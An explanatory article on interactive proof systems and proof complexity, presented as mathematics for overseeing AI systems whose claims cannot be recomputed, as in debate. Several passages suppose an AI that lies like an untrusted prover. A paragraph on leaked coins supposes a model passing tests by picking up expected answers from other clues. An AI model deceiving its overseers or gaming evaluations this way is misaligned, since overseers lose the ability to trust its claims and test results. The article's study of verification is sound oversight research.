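# Interactive proofs, what they verify beyond a single certificate, and their use in AI debate

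## Certificates, verifiers and what an interactive proof is

An interactive proof is a procedure in which an honest verifier with limited computing time checks a claim by questioning a prover that has far more computing power and may lie. Theoretical computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 as a generalisation of the written proof, and within a few years showed that it can verify claims for which nobody knows a written proof of manageable length.

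People who oversee artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They have to judge an AI system's claims about, say, a large program, when the system can carry out computations they cannot repeat. They cannot simply trust the answer, so they have to question the system in a way that would probably expose a false claim. Babai and Moran (1988) present the problem as a legend in which King Arthur recognises the wizard Merlin's superior intellect but does not trust him, and Merlin must still convince him quickly. Some AI researchers have adopted the mathematics of this problem, most directly in debate, where two opposed provers argue before one judge.

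### Problems, certificates and four classes

The theory deals with decision problems, which are infinite families of yes/no questions of one kind, such as "is this number prime?" for every whole number. Each question is an instance, and n stands for its length in symbols. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, a machine that does a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a millisecond, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

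The class P contains the decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is true when each of its variables has been set to true or false. The algorithm substitutes the values and simplifies, which takes little longer than reading the formula.

The problem becomes much harder if the instance contains only the formula and the question is whether any assignment of true and false makes it true. This is satisfiability. Take the formula

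(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Setting x to true, y to false and z to true satisfies all three brackets, which is easy to check. This assignment is a certificate, a single written proof that a deterministic verifier (one that tosses no coins) can check in polynomial time without asking any questions. NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates. If the answer is "no", every purported certificate must fail the check. The definition does not require certificates to be easy to find, and a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments.

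Whether a polynomial-time algorithm could do that search is the P versus NP question, which was still among the problems AI had not solved in November 2026, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). A related conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, was refuted that autumn. It held that satisfiability, even with at most three variables to a bracket, needs 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes an OpenAI algorithm whose exponent is of order n·log log n / √(log n). This exponent eventually drops below cn for every such c, but the running time still outgrows every polynomial, so checking a certificate remains much faster than any known way of finding one.

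coNP is the mirror image of NP: the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Its standard example is unsatisfiability, or UNSAT, the problem of deciding that no assignment makes a given formula true. When the answer is "no", one satisfying assignment settles it. When the answer is "yes", a proof seems to need much more. The formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y)

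is unsatisfiable, and a sceptic can confirm this by trying all four assignments. A formula with a hundred variables would need a list of 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and nobody knows a general method of compressing such lists to polynomial length.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Memory, unlike time, can be reused. An algorithm can write down one assignment, test it, and erase it before writing the next, so it can check all 2ⁿ assignments in the space that one occupies. Satisfiability and unsatisfiability are therefore both in PSPACE. The same method, applied to candidate certificates, shows that all of NP and coNP is in PSPACE.

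The standard hardest problem in PSPACE is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula puts alternating "for all" and "there exists" in front of its variables. For example, "for all x there exists a y such that exactly one of x and y is true" is true, because y can always take the value opposite to x. With the order reversed, "there exists a y such that for all x exactly one of x and y is true" is false, because no single y works for both values of x. Such a formula amounts to a game in which one player picks the "there exists" variables and the other picks the "for all" variables. The natural way to certify that the "there exists" player can win is to write out a reply to every possible line of play, and the number of lines can be exponential.

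### Proofs with questions

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, pointed out that NP captures only proofs that can be "written down in a book". They wanted to formalise proofs that can be "explained in class". An author has to answer every possible objection in advance, whereas a lecturer answers only the questions the audience asks.

László Babai presented a closely related system at the same 1985 conference. According to Babai and Moran, Babai wanted to extend NP just enough to include certain problems about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff hoped to capture the widest possible class of efficiently checkable claims. Babai's verifier reveals every coin toss to the prover, whereas the other system's verifier may keep its tosses secret. Within a year, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser had proved that the two systems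 can verify the same claims. Babai's paper and the one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff later shared the Gödel Prize, according to course notes from the University of Washington.

The definition now in general use, as Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, state it, runs as follows. A verifier V and a prover P both receive the instance x. V also receives a string r of random bits, its private coins, which P never sees. The two then take turns, and each message may depend on everything exchanged so far:

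a₁ = V(x, r), a₂ = P(x, a₁), a₃ = V(x, r, a₁, a₂), a₄ = P(x, a₁, a₂, a₃), …

After a polynomial number of messages V accepts or rejects. V must run in polynomial time. P may be any function at all, including one that no computer could evaluate. V is an interactive proof system for a decision problem if it meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the right answer is "yes", some prover gets V to accept with probability at least 2/3.
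- **Soundness:** if the right answer is "no", no prover gets V to accept with probability above 1/3.

IP is the class of decision problems that have such a verifier. The probabilities in both conditions are over V's coin flips alone, so they do not depend on how likely the prover is to be honest or on which claims tend to come up.

Soundness covers every prover, including one that knows V's program and has unlimited time to look for a weakness in it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) remark, in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coins. Acceptance is strong evidence for "yes", but rejection is no evidence for "no" unless the verifier knows that the prover was competent and trying, since any prover can fail on purpose by answering nonsense. Proving a "no" requires a second protocol,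 built for the opposite question.

Arora and Barak illustrate the definition with a test that lets Arthur, who cannot tell Coke from Pepsi, check Marla's claim that she can. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in the left of two cups, and the other drink goes in the right. Marla then tastes both and names them. If she can tell them apart, she is right every time. If she cannot, tasting gives her no information about the coin toss, so she is right half the time whatever her strategy.

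### How repetition shrinks the error

A guesser passes a single tasting with probability 1/2, but the definition permits at most 1/3. Two tastings reduce the probability to 1/4, and fifty reduce it to 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a million billion. Arthur can require a perfect score here because a genuine taster never makes a mistake.

In other protocols an honest prover sometimes fails because of unlucky coin flips, so the verifier cannot require every run to succeed. Instead, it runs the protocol an odd number of times and takes the majority verdict. If a single run gives the wrong verdict with probability 1/3, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability 3·(1/3)²·(2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or about 26 per cent, which is only a small improvement. More runs reduce the error much further. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of m runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−m/18), which is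 under 0.4 per cent for 101 runs and under 10⁻²⁴ for 1,001.

A cheating prover gains nothing by adapting its tactics to earlier runs. The verifier tosses fresh coins each time, so the prover's chance of fooling it in the next run is at most 1/3 whatever happened before. Running all the copies in parallel also reduces the error and saves rounds, though Arora and Barak note that the error reduction is then harder to prove.

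The figures 2/3 and 1/3 are only a convention, because repetition reduces the error with little extra work. Goldwasser and colleagues originally required an error that falls below 1/nᵏ for every k as the instance length n grows, and their definition yields the same class. Babai and Moran illustrate how small the error can become with a randomised test that exposes any 300-digit composite number more than half the time. The chance that a composite number goes undetected in a thousand independent tests is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a cosmic ray flipping a critical bit in the computer is a more likely source of error. They consider a verdict of primality reached this way much safer than some accepted theorems whose proofs run to thousands of pages. The comparison assumes that the coin flips are truly independent, a question they raise and set aside.

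### Why the verifier needs both coins and a conversation

A verifier that tosses no coins gains nothing by asking questions, however many it asks. Its first question depends only on the instance, so the prover can work it out in advance. The second depends only on the instance and the first answer, so the prover can work that out too, and so on to the end. The prover can therefore write down the whole conversation and hand it over as one document. To check the document, the verifier recomputes each of its questions from what precedes it and confirms that the exchange ends in acceptance.

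The document has polynomial length, so it is a certificate. For a verifier without coins, soundness means that no prover ever wins on a false claim. No such document can therefore exist for a false claim, because a prover could win a live conversation by reading its answers from the document. A deterministic verifier that can question a prover can thus verify exactly the problems in NP, as Arora and Barak prove.

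Nearly the same argument explains why the definition allows a small chance of accepting a false claim, called the soundness error. Repetition can make this error as small as anyone likes, but eliminating it would reduce the class to NP and lose whatever interaction had added. If a verifier tosses coins but never accepts a false claim, then one accepting conversation, written out with the coin tosses that produced it, proves the claim. Wu's *Interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur games* gives this argument for a single message, and it carries over to longer exchanges. The definition does not need to allow the opposite error, rejecting a true claim, because theorists have shown that requiring honest provers to succeed with probability 1 leaves IP unchanged.

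In the class MA, for Merlin–Arthur, the verifier still tosses coins but there is no conversation. The prover, Merlin, sends one message, and only then does the verifier, Arthur, toss coins and run a randomised check, with the same 2/3 and 1/3 thresholds as before. MA contains NP, since Arthur doesn't have to toss coins, and it contains every problem that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with small error, since Arthur can ignore the message. *Randomized Verification*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, gives an example that is not obviously in NP. Given a recipe of additions and multiplications that computes a polynomial, the claim is that a shorter recipe computes the same one. Merlin sends the shorter recipe, and Arthur compares the two on random inputs.

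Most complexity theorists nevertheless expect MA to equal NP. They believe that certain problems require very large circuits (networks of logic gates), which would imply that there are generators that stretch a short random seed into a long string that works as well as real coin tosses in Arthur's check. The seeds are so short that there are only polynomially many, so Arthur can run the check once for each seed and take the majority verdict. He then needs no coins, and Merlin's message becomes an ordinary certificate. This works because Merlin's message is fixed before Arthur runs the check. If Merlin still had answers to give, he could prepare for a short, fixed list of possible questions.

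A short conversation may add little to what a single certificate can verify. Babai proved that in his system, any fixed number of messages above two verifies only what two messages can. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about circuits, those two-message proofs would also verify only problems in NP. In IP, the number of messages can grow with the length of the instance, which lets interactive proofs verify every problem in PSPACE, including quantified Boolean formulas.

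## Why unsatisfiability has no known short certificate

A prover can use a polynomial number of messages to convince a coin-tossing verifier that a formula is unsatisfiable. The conversation would be unnecessary if a short written certificate could prove the same thing. Most complexity theorists believe that no such certificate exists for unsatisfiable formulas in general, but nobody has proved it.

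A single satisfying assignment proves that a formula with n variables is satisfiable, but proving that it is unsatisfiable means ruling out all 2ⁿ assignments. Software testing has the same asymmetry. One crashing input proves that a program has a bug, but proving that no 100-bit input crashes it means ruling out 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

Many unsatisfiable formulas are easy to refute. A formula whose bracketed parts, called clauses, include both (x) and (not x) is obviously unsatisfiable. If no clause has more than two variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the formula is satisfiable. It is not known whether one fixed procedure could verify a polynomial-length certificate for every unsatisfiable formula.

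### What short certificates would imply

UNSAT is coNP-complete, which means that it is in coNP and every other problem in coNP can be translated into it in polynomial time. The translation method comes from work by Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin in the early 1970s. One problem in coNP is deciding whether a map has no valid colouring, meaning one that uses at most three colours and gives neighbouring countries different colours. If the map does have a valid colouring, that colouring is a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Cook and Levin's method turns the verifier's run into a formula. Some variables represent the symbols of the certificate, and others represent the contents of the verifier's memory at each step. The clauses require each step to follow from the one before and the last step to accept. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some colouring passes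 the check, so the map has no valid colouring exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

If every unsatisfiable formula had a polynomial-length certificate, then every uncolourable map would have one too, because we could translate the map into a formula and certify the formula. The same holds for every problem in coNP, so coNP would lie inside NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the reverse inclusion, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then UNSAT is in NP and has short certificates. The claim that UNSAT lacks short certificates is therefore equivalent to NP ≠ coNP, which is conjectured but not proved.

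A proof of that conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm would decide satisfiability, and reversing its answer would decide unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), so NP ≠ coNP was unproved too, and nobody has proved that NP equals coNP either. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether NP equals coNP, because unsatisfiable formulas might still have short certificates that are hard to find.

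In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result shows that the permanent, a function of a matrix, cannot be computed by algebraic circuits of polynomial size, which are recipes that use only addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains why P versus NP stays open: algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so a limit on algebraic circuits need not apply to ordinary circuits. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had lowered his probability of P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, and after this result he put it at 96 per cent (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

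Experts disagree more about when a proof might come. Lance Fortnow does not expect a person or a machine to find one in his lifetime. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far", as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

### Proof systems and resolution

Researchers can work toward proving that no certificate format gives every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate by ruling out formats one at a time. Cook and Robert Reckhow set up the framework for this in 1979. A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment, so a formula φ is unsatisfiable exactly when "not φ" is a tautology. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) gives Cook and Reckhow's definition of a propositional proof system as a polynomial-time function S from strings to tautologies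 whose range is the set of all tautologies. A string π with S(π) = not φ is a refutation of φ. Because S outputs every tautology and nothing else, every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation and no satisfiable formula does.

The definition sets no limit on the length of π, and "polynomial time" here means polynomial in the length of the proof, so writing out the full truth table is a legitimate proof system. Cook and Reckhow observed that some proof system has refutations of length polynomial in the length of the formula, for all unsatisfiable formulas, if and only if NP = coNP.

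Resolution is the best-studied system. It has a single rule: from (A or x) and (B or not x), derive (A or B). A refutation ends when the rule produces the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Take again the unsatisfiable formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

Resolving the first two clauses on y gives (x), and resolving the last two gives (not x). Resolving these against each other gives the empty clause. A checker has to confirm only three applications of the rule.

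Most practical satisfiability solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses values for some variables, and when the guesses lead to a contradiction, it adds a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. Each new clause can be derived by resolution, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" contains a resolution refutation. Any lower bound on the length of resolution refutations is therefore also a lower bound on the solver's running time.

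### Haken's bound

Armin Haken proved the first exponential lower bound for unrestricted resolution in 1985, using the pigeonhole principle that n pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n − 1 holes. The opposite claim can be written as a formula in which the variable xᵢⱼ means that pigeon i sits in hole j. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to sit in some hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause forbids the pair from sharing that hole. The formula is unsatisfiable and has roughly n³/2 clauses. Haken showed that every resolution refutation of it has at least cⁿ clauses for some constant c above 1. A later proof by Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi gives the explicit bound 2^(n/20). With 2,000 pigeons, the formula has about four billion clauses, and every resolution refutation has more than 10³⁰.

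Beame and Pitassi's argument considers only assignments that put exactly one pigeon in each hole and leave one pigeon out. In these assignments, "pigeon i is not in hole j" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole j", so every clause can be rewritten without negations. The refutation starts from clauses about single pigeons and ends in a contradiction that depends on all n of them. Along the way, it must contain a clause that depends on between a third and two thirds of the pigeons. Swapping a pigeon that this clause depends on with one that it doesn't turns the clause from false to true, and each swap requires a different variable in the clause. The clause therefore contains at least 2n²/9 variables.

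Suppose that a refutation had fewer than 2^(n/20) clauses, and call a clause wide if it contains at least n²/10 variables after rewriting. Some variable xᵢⱼ occurs in at least a tenth of the wide clauses. Fixing pigeon i in hole j makes those clauses true, so they drop out, leaving a refutation for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. After about n/3 such steps, no wide clauses are left. But the remaining refutation still involves about 2n/3 pigeons, so by the swapping argument it must contain a clause with at least n²/10 variables. This contradiction shows that the short refutation cannot exist.

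The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to resolution. Pigeonhole formulas have short certificates in stronger systems. In a Frege system, each line of a proof can be any formula, and the rules are the usual textbook ones, such as inferring B from A and "A implies B". Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that Frege systems can express counting well enough to give polynomial-length refutations of the pigeonhole formulas.

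Researchers have since proved lower bounds for systems between resolution and Frege, mainly for bounded-depth Frege systems, which limit how often "and" and "or" may alternate within a line. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) proves that formulas encoding the associative law of multiplication, (xy)z = x(yz), are hard for both resolution and bounded-depth Frege systems. Its proof for bounded depth builds on Johan Håstad's lower bound for the false claim that a grid with an odd number of cells can be divided into pairs of neighbouring cells. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) covers proofs whose lines can also count remainders, but only at depth 2. Nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound for unrestricted Frege systems. Proving NP ≠ coNP requires such a bound for every possible proof system.

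### A 200-terabyte refutation

Computer-generated refutations can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They gave each number a variable and each triple two clauses, one forbidding all red and the other forbidding all blue.

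Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and it takes up less than a kilobyte at one bit per number. No such colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and Heule, Kullmann and Marek's proof of this takes up about 200 terabytes. They split the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processor cores worked through in about two days. They also published a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which others can regenerate the full proof by recomputing parts of it.

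There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits, and the refutation is still far shorter than a list of them all. Its size does not prove that the formula needs a long certificate, since someone may find a shorter argument. The NP versus coNP question concerns how certificate length grows with n, which a single formula cannot show.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 improved what is known about that growth. OpenAI's algorithm handles formulas in which every clause has at most k variables, for any fixed k. With n variables and m clauses it decides satisfiability, and even counts the satisfying assignments, in time

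(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n / √(log n)),

as Fortnow and Gasarch state the bound. The O(…) hides constant factors that may depend on k.

The algorithm uses no randomness, as Dias and Lima (2026) note in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. A step-by-step record of its run on an unsatisfiable formula is therefore a refutation in Cook and Reckhow's sense. A checker confirms that each step follows from the one before and that the final count is zero. The fastest earlier algorithm for three variables per clause took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, but it was randomised. When a randomised search finds no satisfying assignment, its record is only strong evidence that none exists.

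One version of OpenAI's method computes the count indirectly, which Dias and Lima illustrate with two clauses, (x or y) and (y or z). Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Because the clauses share y, one cannot count their solutions separately and multiply. The method replaces y in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is an adjustable number, and scores the clauses arithmetically. The total over all assignments is then 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the clauses are independent, with 3 solutions and 1 solution, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line's slope there is −2, so its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, the true count. For large formulas the line becomes a curve of high degree, and most of the computation goes into finding its slopes and higher rates of change at the points where the formula splits.

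The resulting certificates are subexponential in length but far from polynomial. The exponent in their length stays above n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0 once n is large, while a polynomial-length certificate needs an exponent of order log n. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) therefore propose relying instead on a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it.

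The improvement also does not carry over to all of coNP, whereas polynomial-length certificates for UNSAT would. Translating another problem into a formula can raise the number of variables from n to n² or more. A polynomial in n² is still a polynomial in n, but a bound slightly below 2^(n²) is much worse than 2ⁿ. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that the algorithm therefore gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities.

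The algorithm offers no gain on formulas of realistic size. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, the general bound would fall below 2ⁿ only when n exceeded about 10¹²⁶. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. A record of its run on any formula that fits in a computer's memory would therefore be a record of exhaustive search. Fortnow and Gasarch expect that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice.

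## Proving that two graphs differ by a hidden random test

Like unsatisfiability, graph non-isomorphism is a problem in coNP for which nobody knows a short certificate. The problem is to decide whether two networks have different structures. An interactive proof for it needs only one question and one answer.

### Graphs that look alike

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of lines, called edges, each joining two vertices. Two graphs G₀ and G₁ on the vertices 1 to n are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices can turn G₀ into G₁, that is, if G₁ = πG₀ for some permutation π of the vertices. Here πG₀ is the graph with an edge between π(u) and π(v) exactly when G₀ has an edge between u and v.

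That permutation is a certificate. It has only n entries, and a verifier can apply it to G₀ and compare the result with G₁ edge by edge, so graph isomorphism is in NP. The obvious way to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic is to rule out all n! permutations, of which there are more than two billion billion for 20 vertices.

A short certificate can often prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. It can be any property that relabelling preserves and in which the graphs differ, such as the number of edges or the list of degrees (the degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there). A 6-cycle, or hexagon, and a pair of separate triangles match in both of these properties, since each graph has six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has degree 2. They differ in connectedness, because one can walk along edges between any two vertices of the hexagon but not from one triangle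 to the other. This pair therefore doesn't need an interactive proof, but it is small enough to show one in full.

No known set of properties that a polynomial-time verifier can check separates every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Colour refinement, one attempt, starts with all vertices the same colour and repeatedly recolours each according to the colours of its neighbours. It cannot separate the hexagon from the triangles, because every vertex in both has two neighbours of its own colour. Stronger versions colour groups of vertices. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, recall that Cai, Fürer and Immerman built pairs of graphs that such methods separate only if the size of the groups grows in proportion to the number of vertices, n. Other algorithms separate those pairs easily.

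### The protocol

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, gave the interactive proof, which they had first presented in 1986. The prover claims that G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic. One round runs as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin b, which is 0 or 1, and secretly picks a permutation π, with all n! permutations equally likely.
2. It sends the prover the shuffled graph H = πG_b.
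3. The prover replies with 0 or 1, according to which graph it believes H came from.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply equals b.

Let G₀ be the hexagon with edges 12, 23, 34, 45, 56 and 61, and let G₁ be the two triangles with edges 12, 23, 13, 45, 56 and 46. Suppose the coin comes up 1 and the permutation sends 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 to 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. Edge 12 becomes 41, edge 23 becomes 16, and so on. The verifier sorts the results and sends the list 14, 16, 23, 25, 35, 46. The prover sees that 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, which cannot happen in a hexagon, and replies 1.

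To prove completeness, suppose the two graphs are not isomorphic. H is isomorphic to the graph it came from. It cannot also be isomorphic to the other one, because combining the two permutations would then turn G₀ into G₁. A prover with unlimited time can try every permutation until it finds which graph H came from, so it always answers correctly and the verifier accepts with probability 1.

For soundness, suppose the prover is lying and G₁ = σG₀ for some permutation σ. Shuffling G₁ by π gives the same graph as shuffling G₀ by "first σ, then π". As π ranges over all n! permutations, so does "first σ, then π". A random copy of G₁ therefore has the same distribution as a random copy of G₀, so H contains no information about the coin. Whatever strategy the prover uses, its reply matches b with probability at most 1/2.

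We can check the same fact by counting. If G₀ and G₁ were two differently labelled hexagons, H would be one of the 60 possible hexagons on six labelled vertices. Each of the 60 arises from exactly 12 of the 720 permutations, whichever hexagon the verifier started from.

This test works like Marla's taste test, with a shuffled graph in place of a cup. With a new coin toss in each round, a lying prover passes 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Goldreich and colleagues save time by having the verifier send all the shuffled graphs in one message and the prover return all its replies in another. This parallel repetition is easy to justify here because, if G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, every sequence of 20 coin tosses remains equally likely after the prover has seen all 20 graphs.

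Goldreich and colleagues note that an honest prover can run this protocol in polynomial time, without unlimited computing power, if it can consult an oracle, a black box that answers whether two graphs are isomorphic.

Unlike a certificate, a record of the conversation cannot convince anyone else. The verifier knows its own coin flips, so it could write out twenty correct replies without a prover, even for two isomorphic graphs. For the same reason, a verifier that follows the rules learns only that the claim is true. A dishonest verifier might learn more by sending a third graph and finding out which of the two it matches. Goldreich and colleagues give a second version of the protocol that prevents this. That version is a zero-knowledge proof, which means that even a cheating verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

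### What happens if the coin leaks

A prover that can see b can send it back. It then passes every round even if the graphs are isomorphic, so the soundness error rises from 1/2 to 1 and repetition does not help. A prover that sees π can work out b by undoing the shuffle and comparing the result with the two original edge lists.

A partial leak is also serious. A prover that guesses each coin correctly 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of passing twenty rounds, instead of one in a million. Careless shuffling could cause such a leak. If the verifier only swapped two labels, H would share most of its edges with the graph it came from, and a lying prover could often identify that graph by comparing edge lists.

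An overseer who tests an AI model on questions with known answers similarly relies on the model being unable to pick up the expected answer from some other clue. Some experiments that train models as provers and verifiers use graph isomorphism as their test problem.

Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem implies that a protocol with public coins, which the prover sees, can also prove that two graphs differ, even though the hidden coin seems essential. In their method, the prover proves a claim about the size of a set instead of identifying a graph.

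### Counting instead of hiding

A natural first approach is to count all the labelled graphs isomorphic to G₀ or G₁. The count should be higher when G₀ and G₁ are not isomorphic to each other. In the example, there are 60 labelled hexagons and 10 labelled pairs of triangles, which makes 70, while two isomorphic hexagons would give 60. The difference is small, and it depends on the graphs' symmetry, because a more symmetrical graph has fewer distinct labelled copies.

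Goldwasser and Sipser's method corrects for symmetry by counting pairs, each consisting of a labelled graph H and one automorphism of H. An automorphism of H is a permutation of its vertices that leaves its edge list unchanged. The hexagon has 12 automorphisms, because each of its six rotations can be done with or without a flip. The two triangles have 72, because the corners of each triangle can be rearranged in six ways and the triangles can also swap places.

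| Graph | Labelled copies | Automorphisms of each copy | Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hexagon | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| Two triangles | 10 | 72 | 720 |

The totals agree for every graph on six vertices. If a graph on *n* vertices has *a* automorphisms, each of its labelled copies arises from *a* of the *n*! permutations. The graph therefore has *n*!/*a* copies, each with *a* automorphisms, which gives *n*! pairs. Let S be the set of pairs in which H is isomorphic to G₀ or to G₁. S has *n*! members if the two graphs are isomorphic, since both contribute the same pairs, and 2·*n*! if they are not. For six vertices, these sizes are 720 and 1,440.

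The prover must now show that S has the larger size. The verifier cannot list S when n is large, but it can check a single member. The prover supplies H, the automorphism, and a permutation that turns G₀ or G₁ into H. The verifier then checks both permutations against the edge lists.

The verifier tests the size of S by random hashing, which assigns each member, written as a string of bits, to one of a fixed number of bins. The verifier tosses coins to choose twelve parity tests and sends them to the prover. Each test consists of a random subset of the bit positions and a random choice of "even" or "odd", and a string passes if the number of ones in those positions has the chosen parity. A given string passes each test with probability 1/2 and all twelve with probability 1/4,096. The verifier accepts if the prover returns a member of S that passes all twelve.

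If S has 720 members, the probability that any of them passes is at most 720/4,096, or 17.6 per cent. If S has 1,440 members, their probabilities add up to 35.2 per cent, but this sum overcounts the outcomes in which several members pass. Two different strings pass or fail independently, because they differ in some position and a fresh coin decides whether each test includes that position. The overcount is therefore at most (1,440 × 1,439 / 2) / 4,096², or 6.2 per cent, so at least one member passes with probability at least 29 per cent.

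The verifier could repeat this test many times and see whether the success rate is nearer 29 or 17.6 per cent. It can also widen the gap within a single exchange by asking for an ordered list of ten members of S, repeats allowed, that passes 100 parity tests when joined into one long string. If the graphs are not isomorphic, there are 1,440¹⁰ such lists, and about 30 are expected to pass. If they are isomorphic, there are 720¹⁰ lists, smaller by a factor of 1,024, and the expected number that pass is about 0.03. By Chebyshev's inequality, an honest prover fails to find a passing list at most 3.3 per cent of the time, and a lying prover finds one at most 3 per cent of the time.

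These calculations don't require the tests to be secret. A lying prover can study them for as long as it likes, but usually no answer will pass. However, the verifier has to toss its coins after the two graphs have been chosen. Otherwise, a prover that knew the tests in advance could look for an isomorphic pair that happens to pass.

The method works for any set whose members have short certificates, and *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) states it in that general form. To remove secrecy from an arbitrary interactive proof, the prover shows, roughly, that the set of secret coin sequences on which the verifier would have accepted is large. According to Goldreich and colleagues, this conversion, due to Goldwasser and Sipser, adds at most two messages.

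But the conversion can make the prover's job harder. With private coins, the prover only has to decide which of two graphs H matches, whereas with public coins it has to search a set of at least n! items for one that passes. Being able to decide isomorphism doesn't obviously help with that search. The definition of IP allows this extra work because it puts no limit on the prover's computing time.

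### AM, and why short certificates probably exist

The public-coin protocol puts graph non-isomorphism in the class AM, for Arthur–Merlin. Arthur sends Merlin a string of random bits, Merlin replies once, and Arthur checks the reply without tossing any more coins. AM is a kind of randomised NP, in which Merlin's reply is a certificate for the challenge set by Arthur's string. Most challenges have a valid reply if the claim is true, but few do if it is false. In the class MA, Merlin must send his proof before Arthur tosses his coins.

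Babai proved that any fixed number of public-coin messages above two can be reduced to two. The proof changes the order of the messages. Suppose that Merlin sends a message of ℓ bits, Arthur sends a challenge, and Merlin replies. Arthur can instead go first if he sends enough independent challenges at once to push the error for any one opening message below 2^(−2ℓ). There are only 2^ℓ opening messages, so for a false claim the chance that any of them would let Merlin convince Arthur is below 2^(−ℓ). Merlin therefore gains almost nothing from seeing the challenges before he chooses his opening message, and he can send it together with his reply. Each reordering makes the messages longer by a polynomial factor, so their length stays polynomial after a fixed number of reorderings but may not if that number grows with n.

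A similar counting argument, which Goldreich and colleagues credit to Sipser, shows that the randomness is needed only to find one good challenge for each input length. Repeating the test can push the error probability on every n-bit input below 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ such inputs, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one challenge r gives the right verdict on all of them. Anyone who trusted r could treat Merlin's reply to it as an ordinary certificate of non-isomorphism. But nobody knows how to compute such an r in polynomial time, or how to check one that an untrusted prover supplies.

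Arthur could replace his coins with a suitable short list of challenges, which *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (2012) calls a hitting set. The certificate would then consist of Merlin's replies to every challenge on the list. This approach starts from a version of the protocol in which an honest Merlin always succeeds, which exists for every problem in AM. If the claim is true, Merlin can answer the whole list. If it is false, most of the possible challenges have no valid reply, and the list only has to include one of them.

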